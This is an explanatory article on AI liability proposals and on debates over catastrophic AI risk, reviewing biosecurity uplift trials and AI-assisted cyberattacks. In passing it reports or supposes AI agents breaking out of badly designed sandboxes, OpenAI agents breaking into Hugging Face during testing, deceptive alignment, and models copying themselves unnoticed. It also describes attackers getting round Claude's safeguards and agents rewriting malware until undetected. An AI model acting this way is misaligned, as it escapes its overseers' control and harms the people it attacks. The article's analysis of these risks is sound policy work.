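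A bigger problem is that a near miss may never happen. Under Shavell's general rule, if a company has only a one in ten chance of being held liable, damages should be ten times the harm. In Weil's example, that would raise the punitive damages to $20 billion, which might bankrupt the developer and bring back the original problem. Weil accepts that his proposal would not work well if smaller accidents are unlikely to precede catastrophes.

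### Strict liability or negligence?

Weil combines these punitive damages with strict liability. He argues that negligence law requires only established precautions, whereas a company that pays for all the harm it causes has a reason to invent better ones. In a 2026 manuscript that Ramakrishnan discusses, Weil adds that negligence law cannot deal with dangerous behaviour that nobody knows how to predict or prevent, because a court cannot name a precaution the developer should have taken.

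Ramakrishnan disagrees and argues that releasing the model can itself be negligent. He cites Lance v. Wyeth (2014), in which the Pennsylvania Supreme Court held that a company breaches its duty if it sells a drug that it knows or should know is too harmful for anyone to use.

He also argues that negligence gives companies better incentives when they face bankruptcy. Under strict liability, a company that cannot pay for a catastrophe gains little from making it less severe. Under negligence, taking care gives it a chance of owing nothing at all. In one of his examples, a developer with $5 billion in assets faces a possible catastrophe costing $200 billion. It can choose between three safety programmes:

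| Cost of programme | Chance of catastrophe | Total expected cost to society | Total expected cost to the company under strict liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 1 percent | $2.01 billion | $60 million |
| $50 million | 0.5 percent | $1.05 billion | $75 million |
| $200 million | 0.1 percent | $400 million | $205 million |

Society would be best off with the $200 million programme, but strict liability leads the company to choose the cheapest one. A negligence rule works better if courts accept the middle programme as reasonable care, because the company could then spend $50 million on it and owe no damages. But if courts insisted on the $200 million programme, the company would still be better off financially choosing the cheapest and risking bankruptcy. The example supports Ramakrishnan's view that negligence reduces the problem, but it also shows that much of the problem remains,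 and he accepts that it would still be severe.

Their other main disagreement is about benefits that developers cannot charge for. An open-weight model might help some attackers but help defenders more. Under strict liability, its developer would pay for the attacks it enabled without receiving anything for those it prevented. Weil would solve this by subsidizing useful AI research. Ramakrishnan thinks subsidies precise enough to do this would take a lot of expertise to run and are unlikely to be enacted soon.

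### The Future of Life Institute's model bills

The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), published in July, summarises a model bill that would make strict liability law without waiting for courts. The full text, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, would apply to developers that had used more than 10^26 operations in a training run. They would be liable for a catastrophe that involved any of the following:

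- at least 100 deaths;
- at least 500 people with substantial injuries or illness;
- more than $1 billion in property damage over twelve months;
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure.

If several frontier developers contributed to a model, victims could collect the full amount from any of them. Contracts that passed the cost on to customers would be void. Deployers and users would owe nothing under the act, although other laws would still apply to them.

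This fits the invented example, where the developer can take the cheapest precaution. It fits less well if a hospital ignores the developer's instructions and connects a model to equipment it was never meant to control. The bill also doesn't require insurance or minimum assets, so a developer with $2 billion would still have too little reason to prevent a $10 billion loss.

One clause of the bill makes developers of open-weight models liable for reasonably foreseeable catastrophes that occur within five years of release, while the general rule has no foreseeability requirement or time limit. If courts read that clause as replacing the general rule, developers would face less liability for publishing a model's weights than for keeping them on their own servers.

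The Future of Life Institute's other bill, the *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*, describes frontier developers as "best positioned to prevent harm" because they control the design, the training data and the test results. This is close to calling them the least-cost avoiders. But the bill spreads liability more widely than the strict liability bill. If a defective model causes harm, deployers and distributors whose actions were a proximate cause would also be liable.

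### Capped liability and the nuclear model

Nuclear liability law offers a different compromise. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, explain that the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 caps the industry's liability for an accident at the maximum insurance available to it. Victims can expect quick compensation up to the cap. Operators that fail to secure their plants properly are also liable for harm caused by third parties, so the wrongdoer is not always the only one responsible for misuse.

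The cap leaves the public to bear the largest losses. Weil thinks this is a poor model for AI because regulators know how to make a nuclear plant safe, but nobody can write rules that would make an arbitrarily capable AI system safe. He argues that developers should therefore bear the risk of the worst outcomes themselves or through private insurers.

Oxford Law Blogs describes another proposal to make the industry pay for the largest risks. Frontier companies would share liability for catastrophic damage that one of them could not afford to cover alone. This would give them a reason to monitor each other, but it would also make careful companies pay for damage caused by a careless rival. Even their combined assets might not cover another pandemic.

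*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) proposes compulsory government insurance, with fees based on each developer's risk. Experts, including the developers themselves, would estimate that risk through a survey designed to reward honest answers. In the invented example, the developer would pay $10 million a year without the safeguard and $2 million with it. It would buy the safeguard even if it had few assets, because it would pay for the risk every year rather than only after a catastrophe. This incentive would depend on the estimates. If the experts thought the risk was a tenth as large, the safeguard would save the developer only $800,000 a year in fees.

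### Contracts and a presumption against users

Ball prefers contracts to tort law for most harms. In his proposal, AI systems acting for developers and their business customers would negotiate who pays if something goes wrong. A florist might get generous terms, and a hospital stricter ones. In exchange, developers would be protected from tort claims.

This could work well between companies that know the risks. But as a reader commented on Ball's article, the hardest cases involve injured people who have no contract with the developer. Ball suggests contracts could include compensation for third parties, although those people would have no say in the terms. He also says his system would not suit catastrophes such as an accidental pandemic. For those, he suggests collective insurance like the nuclear industry's, or narrow technical standards.

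A16z would have the law presume that users are liable for what they prompt a model to produce. Victims could overcome this presumption if the developer was clearly responsible, for instance because it designed a product to commit wrongdoing. The firm also suggests that legislators consider capping damages, and that each defendant pay only for its own share of the fault, which lawyers call *several liability*. But it allows for special rules for greater dangers, including harms to society as a whole.

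In a catastrophe, the general rules would leave victims uncompensated for most of their losses. If a jury in the invented example assigned 90 percent of the fault to the attacker, the victims could collect only $100,000 of his $9 billion share. The developer would owe only the remaining $1 billion. A16z wants this protection for startups that caused only part of a harm, but it would make the victims, rather than the startup, bear the attacker's unpaid share.

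The table below shows how much the $4 million safeguard would save the developer with $2 billion in assets under different rules. The $500 million cap is also invented.

| Rule | Yearly saving to the developer | Would it buy the safeguard? |
|---|---|---|
| Strict liability capped at $500 million | $0.4 million | No |
| Several liability for 10 percent of the harm | $0.8 million | No |
| Strict liability without a cap | $1.6 million | No |
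| Negligence, if courts require the safeguard | $2 million | No |
| Fee or insurance premium based on the full expected harm | $8 million | Yes |

### What insurers cover and exclude

Liability insurance routinely pays for ordinary injuries, but Geistfeld (2026), in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, points out that many victims already have their own cover, such as health insurance. Strict liability would add more duplicate cover, which people would pay for through higher prices. This is a good argument against strict liability for everyday accidents, but a much weaker one against a rule limited to catastrophes.

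Trout (2025) says in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that insurance policies typically exclude the catastrophic risks that frontier developers create. Shavell notes that American law sometimes forbids insurance against punitive damages. This complicates Weil's proposal, which would have legislators require more insurance for more dangerous models but relies on punitive damages to make developers pay for the largest risks.

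Weil's requirement would bar a developer from deploying a model unless it could afford insurance or raise enough money to cover the risk itself. Insurers would then act rather like licensing authorities. They could charge less for safer models, inspect developers' practices and refuse to cover reckless developers.

Insurance can also make companies less careful, since someone else pays for the harm. Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, describes cases in which insurers set prices too low in order to win customers, or encouraged customers to hide information. He recommends requiring insurance only for catastrophic risks. Ideally, he would have the major developers jointly own a specialised insurer, which would give each of them an interest in the others' safety. He would not let a developer meet the requirement through a subsidiary that insured only its parent company, because the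 company would still bear the risk.

Trout doubts that such an insurer would emerge without government intervention. Abraham and Sharkey (2026), in *Untangling AI Liability*, expect the availability of insurance to influence how much liability is reasonable to impose. This could create a deadlock, because courts may hesitate to impose liability that nobody can insure, while insurers have little reason to develop cover for liability that courts do not impose. A legal requirement could break the deadlock.

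### Does liability discourage developers from investigating risks?

Ramakrishnan's most troubling argument is that liability can discourage companies from learning how dangerous their products are, because a company that never looks for dangers leaves less evidence for a future lawsuit. If a developer finds a danger and releases the model anyway, its findings may help victims prove that the model caused their injuries, and proof that the company knew of the danger may lead to punitive damages.

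Makers of other dangerous products face the same temptation, but regulators often require them to test. Ramakrishnan thinks the problem is worse for AI because society depends on developers to discover the risks. Liability may also encourage developers to publish a model's weights, since victims would then find it harder to prove that the model was involved.

Negligence law, however, already gives developers a reason to test, since courts may treat skipped tests as carelessness. Kierans and colleagues argue that documentation lowers a responsible company's exposure to liability, relying partly on research about nuclear security with judges, lawyers and insurers. But that research concerned evidence of good management, while Ramakrishnan is worried about evidence that the product is dangerous, which a company may be much less eager to collect.

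Under strict liability, a developer has to pay whether or not it knew of the danger, which removes one reason to stay ignorant. Weil also argues that strict liability rewards developers for finding new ways to reduce risk. Ramakrishnan answers that it makes evidence of causation even more damaging, because victims would not also have to prove carelessness. He adds that juries would still punish a company that knew about a danger. The punitive damages Weil proposes would not require proof of recklessness, which weakens the point about juries, but a developer would still have a reason to avoid creating evidence of causation.

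Legislators could also discourage developers from remaining ignorant of their models' risks. The Future of Life Institute's product liability bill would require developers to keep test results and other safety records for six years. If records were missing, a court could assume that they would have hurt the developer's case. Poor testing would also count as evidence that the model was defective. The institute's strict liability bill has no such provisions. A16z prefers to protect companies that promptly report model failures to a federal agency, by barring the use of those reports in lawsuits, much as the law already does for some reports of cyberattacks.

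Ramakrishnan suggests making developers pay extra damages if they fail to investigate harms or hire independent auditors, and in some cases holding their directors personally liable. He doubts these measures would be enough, and concludes that the law must require developers to investigate their risks and let independent parties check the work before anyone is hurt. In September 2024, he had argued in the Wall Street Journal that tort law was the best way to regulate AI and that detailed rules might be premature. He now writes that highly dangerous capabilities are emerging while the understanding of AI safety is still at an early stage.

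## What do critics mean when they call catastrophic risks speculative?

The question of who should pay for a catastrophe matters only if one could plausibly happen. Many critics of frontier laws call the danger speculative, but they use the word for at least five different claims:

- No AI catastrophe has ever happened.
- Nobody has tested the chain of events that would lead to one.
- Models add little to what search engines and textbooks already provide.
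- Estimates of the probability rest on no sound method.
- Attention to remote harms displaces attention to present ones.

These claims need different evidence. A laboratory study showing that a model made it much easier to grow a dangerous virus would refute the claim that models add little, but not the claim that no catastrophe has happened.

### Misuse and loss of control

Critics may also have different catastrophes in mind. In a misuse scenario, a person uses a model to do harm, for instance by making a weapon. In a loss-of-control scenario, an AI system causes harm nobody intended by pursuing a goal its developer never meant it to have, and people cannot stop it. A critic who finds loss of control far-fetched may still worry about misuse by terrorists.

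Narayanan and Kapoor take roughly this position in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They write that the risk of bioweapons "is real" but is no more an AI risk than an internet risk. They call catastrophic misalignment, in which a system acts against the intentions of its developer or user, by far the most speculative risk they discuss.

Under one definition, a risk is speculative if we do not know whether the true risk is zero, but more research could settle the question. In early 2025, astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2 percent chance of hitting the earth in 2032. It was either on course to hit or it wasn't, and further measurements settled the matter. A 10 percent chance of nuclear war in the next decade is different, because it mostly reflects how unpredictable the future is, and more observation would not remove that uncertainty.

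On this definition, a speculative risk can still be large. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, disputes that such risks can be put in a separate category and then given low priority. The asteroid example rather supports the reply, since nobody would have wanted astronomers to stop measuring at 2 percent. But Narayanan and Kapoor also want more measurement, including research on risks and monitoring of how people use AI. They have kept their view since, and in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* they explained that they had not meant to trivialise the task of adapting to AI.

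LeCun's criticism is mainly about loss of control. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, computer science's highest prize, with Hinton and Bengio, and is the only one of the three who is not deeply worried about AI. He has left Meta to found AMI Labs but has not changed his mind. In Forlini's *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (2026), he calls the recent incidents with AI agents "totally preventable" and blames badly designed sandboxes. He may be right about the sandboxes, but if a company could have prevented an accident, that is usually a reason to require it to prevent such accidents.

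LeCun gave more reasons in Seoul that October. According to 박's *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* (2026), a Korean news report, he said that present AI is not clever enough to control humanity, and that it improves gradually in many fields, so an all-powerful system cannot suddenly appear. On misuse, he said that developers can fine-tune language models not to give dangerous answers, though users of open-weight models can undo this. He also said that with proper safety standards, developing AI is safer than building jets. This is an odd comparison for an opponent of SB 1047, because regulators have to certify a new airliner before it carries passengers.

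Ng hasn't changed his mind either. Constantin (2026), in *Andrew Ng calls the AI extinction warnings science fiction*, reports that Ng told a US Senate forum in December 2023 that AI had roughly a one in 10 million chance of causing human extinction over a century. In September 2026, he called such warnings "much more science fiction than science". After the summer's incidents, *Halloween 2026* (2026), an unsigned article in his newsletter, The Batch, recommended better software engineering and safety practices rather than a pause in development. One can therefore treat misbehaving agents as a serious engineering problem without expecting them to end civilisation.

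Li, by contrast, objected to SB 1047 because of its effects on open development and university research, which would be a reason to oppose the bill even if the risk were large. In August 2026, she said that Silicon Valley should examine its own part in the public's fear of AI, according to 小小's *AI越来越强，人却越来越怕* (2026), a Chinese news report. Her position on weaponising AI has changed. In 2018, she said it went against her principles, but *'Godmother of AI' once said weaponizing AI went against her principles* (Gioino, 2026) reports that she now says war has always used the latest tools. We can infer little from this change about how likely she thinks a catastrophe is.

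### No catastrophe has happened

Martin Casado, an investor at a16z, makes this argument in *Base AI Policy on Evidence, Not Existential Angst* (Casado, 2024). Many people called GPT-2, an OpenAI language model from 2019, too dangerous to release. Companies have since offered far more powerful models for years, with what Casado calls "minimal effects on the threat landscape". People also predicted that deepfakes would skew the 2024 presidential election, but Casado had not seen a single meaningful example of this.

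These are fair points against vague warnings. As of December 2026, no publicly known attack or accident involving a frontier model had killed people on the scale that frontier laws address. But a few years without a catastrophe are weak evidence that the risk is small. If the chance of a catastrophe had been 5 percent in each of the four years since ChatGPT appeared, the chance of getting through all four without one would still have been about 81 percent.

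The record also comes from models that developers have already replaced. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal points out that analysts can fit a trend to deaths from terrorism, but AI has caused far too few deaths to do the same. A trend fitted to AI deaths would probably predict a very low chance of extinction, but only for current technology. Similarly, the false alarm over GPT-2 is weak evidence about a model that can find serious flaws in an operating system.

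Casado adds that AI already drives cars more safely than people do. Narayanan and Kapoor partly credit regulators for the good safety record of self-driving cars. Officials could revoke a company's licence, and when Cruise lost its licence, it fell further behind Waymo, its more cautious competitor.

Only a catastrophe could refute this claim outright, and by then legislators would have waited too long. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, concede that existential risks are necessarily somewhat speculative for this reason. A near miss would weaken the claim sooner if it showed that only luck or a last-minute intervention had prevented a disaster.

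### Nobody has tested the path to a catastrophe

*AI as Normal Technology* has the most developed version of this claim, and it concerns loss of control. In a famous thought experiment, an AI system's only goal is to make paperclips. It works out that power would help, takes over the world and turns everything people need to survive into paperclips. Narayanan and Kapoor think this scenario would fail at an early step, because a system has to perform reliably on less important decisions before an organisation trusts it with important ones. If a robot sent to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible ignored traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its owners would switch it off and redesign it.

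A harder case is *deceptive alignment*, in which a system behaves well during testing and causes harm once it has enough power. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that researchers have observed some deception in leading models. But they see deceptive alignment as an engineering problem, because developers can examine a model's internal workings and use other AI systems to detect deception. Much of the protection would come from measures outside the model, such as better computer security and human approval of important decisions.

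This argument could be wrong because a system might pass every early test and then do serious harm when given more access. Organisations might also grant access without asking for proof of reliability, perhaps because their competitors do. Customers' caution also cannot prevent harm that a system does before they adopt it. OpenAI's agents, for example, broke into Hugging Face while OpenAI was still testing them.

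Narayanan and Kapoor also expect AI to spread slowly through the economy, which would give people time to notice problems. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, accepts that the effects may arrive gradually at first but says it does not follow that AI is like earlier technologies.

Nobody can ethically test the whole path to a catastrophe, but researchers can test its parts. They can check whether a model deceives its testers, whether it can copy itself to another computer, and whether its developer would notice. If every part worked under realistic conditions, it would be hard to keep calling the path untested. If one essential part kept failing as models improved, that would support the critics. As Amodei writes in *The Adolescence of Technology*, some of the least sensible voices in 2023 and 2024 did demand extreme action without evidence to justify it.

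The claim that the risks are speculative is much weaker for misuse. Attackers have already shut down hospitals with ransomware and mailed anthrax without help from AI. It is still uncertain how much a model would help future attackers.

### Models add little to existing tools

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, set out six steps for assessing marginal risk, adapted from computer security. They developed the method for open-weight models and tried it on several harms, including using AI to find software flaws.

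| Step | What an analyst asks | Answer for finding software flaws, in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | Who would do what, and with what resources? | Lone hackers, small groups or states look for flaws they can exploit |
| Existing risk | How serious is the danger without the model? | Attackers already have automated tools, and need only one flaw that defenders have missed |
| Existing defences | What already protects people? | Several layers of security, searches by defenders, and rewards for people who report flaws |
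| Added risk | What does the model change? | No known case of attackers succeeding with open-weight models |
| Ease of defence | How easily can defenders respond to the added risk? | Defenders can use the same models to find and repair flaws |
| Uncertainty | What does the answer take for granted? | Defenders have better tools, use them, and keep their advantage as models improve |

As an invented example, suppose criminals shut down ten hospitals a year with existing tools, and a new model would raise this to sixteen. If hospitals used the model to repair their software and this brought the number down to twelve, the marginal risk would be two extra shutdowns a year, and society would also have to pay for the repairs. An analyst who left out the effect of the repairs would report six extra shutdowns, and one who ignored the existing risk would blame the model for all sixteen.

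Kapoor and colleagues concluded that the marginal risk in this case was low in 2024. But they found that open-weight models added considerable risk of sexual images made without a person's consent, and that plausible defences were hard to find. They also reviewed seven earlier studies of misuse and found gaps in the reasoning of six, though they stressed that this did not make those studies wrong.

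The 2024 answer on software flaws is now out of date. Some models can find critical flaws without human help, so an analyst would have to reassess the added risk and whether defenders still have the advantage. Defenders get a head start when a developer gives them a hosted model first, but attackers and defenders get an open-weight model on the same day. Finding a flaw first also does little for a hospital that takes months to install the patch.

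Casado says policy should focus on marginal risk, but he defines it more narrowly than Kapoor and colleagues do, as a new class of risk that requires a "paradigmatic shift in policy". A model that doubled the number of ransomware attacks would add a great deal of marginal risk by their definition but might add none by his, because ransomware is an old crime. His definition makes it much easier to conclude that existing law is enough. In 2024, he described the discussion of AI's marginal risks as still based mostly on "research questions and hypotheticals". The federal testing his firm has since proposed would help answer those questions.

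A model's marginal risk also depends on what it is compared with. Suppose each new model makes an attack 10 percent more likely to succeed than the last one did. Comparing each model only with its predecessor will show a small marginal risk every time, yet after ten models an attack would be about 2.6 times as likely to succeed. Regulators therefore need to compare a model with a fixed starting point as well as with its newest competitor.

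An experiment could refute the claim that models add little. Researchers would give one group a model and the internet, give a similar group only the internet, and compare how far each got with a difficult task. Kapoor and colleagues cite two studies from 2024 that found language models did not significantly increase access to information needed for a biological attack. But newer models may give different results, and access to information may not be an attacker's main obstacle.

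This claim has little bearing on loss of control. A textbook cannot act on its own, so it is not a meaningful baseline for the risk that a model escapes human control. Kapoor and colleagues left AI takeover out of their analysis. They also warn that their framework does not account for unforeseen risks or weigh a model's risks against its benefits.

### Probability estimates have no sound method

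In a 2024 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a forecaster has three ways to support a probability, and that none of them can justify an estimate of the chance that AI will cause human extinction.

An insurer estimates a driver's risk from the records of similar drivers, whom statisticians call a reference class. Extinction by AI has no reference class. Forecasters have tried using animal extinctions and the industrial revolution, but neither shows whether people could build a superintelligent system or lose control of it.

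A forecaster can also calculate a probability from a theory. This works fairly well for asteroids, because astronomers have seen thousands of small impacts, know how frequency falls with size, and can estimate what size would cause a global catastrophe. Forecasters have no comparable theory of how technology and governments will develop.

Forecasters have to rely on personal judgment, and their judgments differ greatly. In late 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament in which AI experts and people with excellent forecasting records spent months trying to persuade each other, but few changed their minds. The median AI expert put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 percent, while the median forecasting expert put it at 0.38 percent. Even among the AI experts, the middle half of the estimates ran from 0.25 to 12 percent.

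Someone who greatly exaggerates rare dangers could still have an excellent forecasting record on other questions. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who always knows the true probability, and another who also knows it but never gives an answer below 1 percent. Under a common scoring rule, it would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts to be 95 percent sure that the better forecaster came out ahead. They assume that the two forecast different events. If both answered the same questions, it would take roughly a hundred thousand, which is still more than five a day for fifty years.

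The critics suspect that most errors are overestimates, partly because people who already worry about extinction are more likely to make forecasts about it. But their objection to the method also applies to low estimates. The forecasting experts' median is about 38,000 times Ng's estimate of one in 10 million, which has no reference class or tested theory behind it either.

Molly Hickman, who works for the forecasting site Metaculus, defends probabilities in *A case for nuanced risk assessment*. She argues that they make forecasters accountable, because others can see who predicts AI progress accurately, and that they can complement scenarios and predictions in words. This is a good argument for forecasting events that happen often enough to check, which Narayanan and Kapoor also support, but it does little to justify estimates of extinction risk. To answer the criticism, forecasters would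 need a tested theory linking AI systems' capabilities to the amount of harm they cause, or a long record of predicting rare AI accidents.

A reader of the essay made the more damaging objection that if nobody can estimate the risk, Narayanan and Kapoor cannot be confident in their claim that restricting AI development would probably increase it. Their criticism shows that the size of the risk is unknown, not that it is low. How legislators should act on an unknown risk is a separate question.

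Lawmakers also do not need to estimate the chance of extinction to justify frontier AI laws. SB 1047 would have covered a cyberattack on critical infrastructure that caused $500 million of damage, and analysts can roughly estimate the chance of such an attack by extrapolating from the many smaller ones. Improvements in AI make that estimate unreliable, but it rests on much more evidence than a guess about superintelligence does.

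### Remote harms displace present ones

Some critics accept that a catastrophe is possible but think it gets too much attention. *Red teaming existential risk from AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that the focus on extinction distracts from harms people can already observe. In Cerf's *Michael I. Jordan on AI* (2026), Jordan, a pioneer of machine learning, says that talk about superintelligence is fine as science fiction but "very, very harmful" once it dominates public debate. Narayanan and Kapoor say that if AI is a normal technology, risks such as discrimination, job losses, inequality, mass surveillance and the decline of the free press become far more important than catastrophes.

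There is some evidence that attention to catastrophic risks displaces attention to present harms in research. Narayanan and Kapoor complain that AI safety researchers concentrate on what models could do, while very little is known about how criminals actually use them. Evidence of displacement is harder to find in legislation, since frontier safety bills are a small minority of AI bills. Constantin notes that the European Union's AI Act lists disinformation, loss of control and lowered barriers to weapons in the same passage. The displacement claim would be more convincing if legislators had dropped bills on present harms to make room for the frontier laws they passed.

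Someone who objects to frontier laws on these grounds should also want strong laws on present harms. Jotwell, a site that reviews legal scholarship, points out that Narayanan and Kapoor's argument does not extend to laws on misinformation, deepfakes, lost jobs or environmental damage. Critics who also oppose those laws need a different argument.

The conflict is more serious when a measure against one danger makes another worse. Keeping powerful models in the hands of a few companies might help contain a superintelligent system, but Narayanan and Kapoor argue that it would also reduce competition and concentrate power. Publishing model weights would have the opposite effects. Other measures avoid this conflict. Narayanan and Kapoor say that transparency requirements for developers, reporting of harmful incidents and protection for whistleblowers would help whichever side is right about catastrophic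 risk.

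## What does the evidence on catastrophic risk show?

Critics who say that no AI catastrophe has happened are right so far. As of early December 2026, nobody had publicly traced a mass-casualty event to an AI model. The Tumbler Ridge shooting is perhaps the closest case, but no court has decided whether ChatGPT made any difference to the attack.

The other meanings of "speculative" depend on what models can do and what people have already done with them. The evidence comes in three grades:

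- *Observed harm*: AI has contributed to harm of this kind outside a test.
- *Demonstrated capability*: a model has done something the scenario requires, usually in a test, but the harm itself has not occurred.
- *Extrapolation*: the scenario includes steps that nobody has demonstrated, so its likelihood rests on trends, theory or expert opinion.

A scenario is only as well supported as its weakest step. For example, if a model has been shown to give expert advice about viruses but no novice has managed to use that advice in a laboratory, it is still an extrapolation to say that a novice could use it to start an epidemic.

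### Written tests of biology

The Virology Capabilities Test, from 2025, covers practical problems in virus research, such as why an experiment went wrong. For each question, respondents must select every correct statement from a list. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, notes that OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94 percent of the virologists who took the test, on questions in their own specialties. The virologists could look things up but could not consult colleagues or AI.

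This refutes the idea that models only repeat what a beginner could find in a textbook. But the test measures how well a model answers an expert's questions, and a beginner may not know what to ask or notice when an answer is wrong. Anthropic, whose Claude models have also improved on the test, accepts that test scores are not enough and that evaluations need to involve real people.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested 57 biology novices on eight sets of computer-based problems. Some participants could use several frontier models, while others had only the internet. The longest tasks allowed up to 13 hours. The novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without it, and they beat experts on three of the four tests that had an expert comparison. Nearly 90 percent reported little difficulty getting sensitive information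 despite the models' safeguards.

The headline figure overstates how competent the novices were. *Novice Uplift?*, a commentary, reports that their accuracy rose from about 5 percent to about 17 percent. Ten people without a science background also produced the results on six of the eight tests. More worryingly, the models often did better alone than the novices using them, so people who learn to use the models well might gain considerably more.

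### Trials in a laboratory

Testing whether this advice helps in practice requires watching people try to follow it. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind. In the summer of 2025, the researchers let 153 people with almost no laboratory experience use an equipped laboratory in Massachusetts for eight weeks. They gave about half, chosen at random, access to the internet and to frontier models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the filters that normally block dangerous topics switched off. The rest had only the internet. Nobody taught either group any techniques.

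The participants worked on tasks that resemble the steps for producing a virus from its genetic sequence, but with a virus not known to cause disease. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks (5.2 percent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). In the AI group, 69 percent succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55 percent in the other group, a difference just short of statistical significance. Both groups said YouTube had helped them more than any single model.

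The result fell short of what the written tests might have led people to expect, but it does not show that AI made no difference. Hong and colleagues had expected about 19 percent of the internet group and 40 percent of the AI group to succeed. So few people succeeded that the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. When the researchers pooled the tasks afterwards, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps tracked.

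The trial was easier than a real attack in some ways. The researchers supplied the equipment and materials, simplified some tasks, and did not ask anyone to combine the steps into one project. A real attacker would also have to avoid being caught. But an attacker could take longer than eight weeks and use better models.

An earlier pilot study, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), also compared people who had an AI model with people who had only the internet. The participants, employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory, did a simpler task with harmless bacteria. There were at most ten of them, too few to support firm conclusions.

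### Did the novices fail, or did the models?

In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (November 2026), Rodriguez, Mak and Admans challenged the common reading of the 2025 trial as proof that the need for hands-on skill protects the world from amateur virologists. They and colleagues at RAND and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio reviewed the participants' laboratory notebooks and conversations with the models.

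They focused on one task in which participants had to choose the right materials from a list before doing any practical work. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as choosing correctly. Only 12 of them (21 percent) went on to succeed, which suggested that most had failed for lack of manual skill. But many of the 56 had asked for both right and wrong materials, and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 had used both the right materials and the right method, so the success rate among people who chose correctly was 41 percent.

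So bad advice from the models explains at least part of the failure. But the people who chose correctly may have been more able, in which case better advice would not have raised everyone else to 41 percent. Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly worded questions better. They think a new trial might find a larger effect, but nobody has published one yet. The 2025 trial is therefore good evidence about the models available then, but much weaker evidence about later ones.

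The September 2026 review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* cites research in which current frontier models accurately guided a user through recovering a live virus. It still concludes that AI may help much more with computer analysis than with physical laboratory work.

### People who already have skills

Laboratory trials have so far tested novices, because critics and supporters of frontier laws both worry about how many more people could become dangerous. Trained biologists are a smaller group, but they can spot an AI's wrong answers and already know how to handle equipment. The FBI concluded that a scientist at a US Army laboratory sent the 2001 anthrax letters. AI might therefore make some experts dangerous well before beginners.

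Planning exercises provide some evidence for this. In its system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic reported that biologists with doctorates scored 0.64 out of 1 with AI and 0.37 with only the internet when they wrote plans for a catastrophic biological scenario. Even the best plans were not fully workable, and the exercise did not test whether anyone could carry them out.

Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a smaller exercise that the AI company ran before releasing its Beam model. The exercise tested whether Beam helped novices plan the reconstruction of a dangerous virus more than Kimi K3, the Chinese open-weight model, already did. The novices who used Beam scored lower, but the difference was not statistically significant, and nobody tested the plans in a laboratory. More importantly, the exercise did not measure whether Kimi K3 is itself safe. Reflection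 says it is in the early stages of laboratory trials for more capable models.

Outside biology, skilled people have already used AI to work on weapons. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a group in northern Yemen that used Claude to develop software for a guided rocket and conducted a live field test. In the weapons projects it describes, the users already had the hardware and expertise. AI may therefore add more in skilled hands than a trial of undergraduates would show.

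Anthropic also reported that it had blocked scientists who hid the purpose of their biological research and got around its restrictions on users from certain countries. According to The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, the company withheld the researchers' names partly because it was unsure of their aims. One had asked for help with a grant application for experiments on the chikungunya virus, which mosquitoes spread. A legitimate vaccine researcher using a VPN might look much the same. These cases show that developers see suspicious activity, but they don't show that it led to biological harm.

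### Cyberattacks

Hacking is the main way people have deliberately used AI to do serious damage so far. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that hackers it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude to do most of the work in an espionage campaign against large technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic believed this was the first documented case of its kind.

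By September 2026, Anthropic had seen criminals, political activists and other states' spies adopt the same approach. A group the company linked to Russian intelligence targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. Its AI agents checked whether security software detected the group's malware and, if so, rewrote the malware until it was no longer detected. Criminals probably connected with ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment, used one breached software company to reach about 200 of its customers. In another part of that operation, AI agents did nearly all the work of collecting login tokens from more than 40 organisations in about 34 hours.

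Anthropic concluded that attackers no longer need advanced skills to carry out sophisticated attacks. This is a strong claim, given that the company sees only its own customers and selects its most notable cases. It also sells both the product and the safeguards, and outsiders cannot check most of the details. Still, the account is hard to dismiss as marketing because it describes thieves using the company's own models for weeks.

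*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports less dramatic results from a controlled trial done at RAND for AISI. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 people attempted a series of hacking challenges, half of them with AI tools. On the easiest complete attack, AI raised the success rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among technically trained people. However, most of the differences on complete attacks were not statistically significant, and almost nobody finished the harder attacks, with or without AI.

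There are several ways to reconcile the trial with Anthropic's cases:

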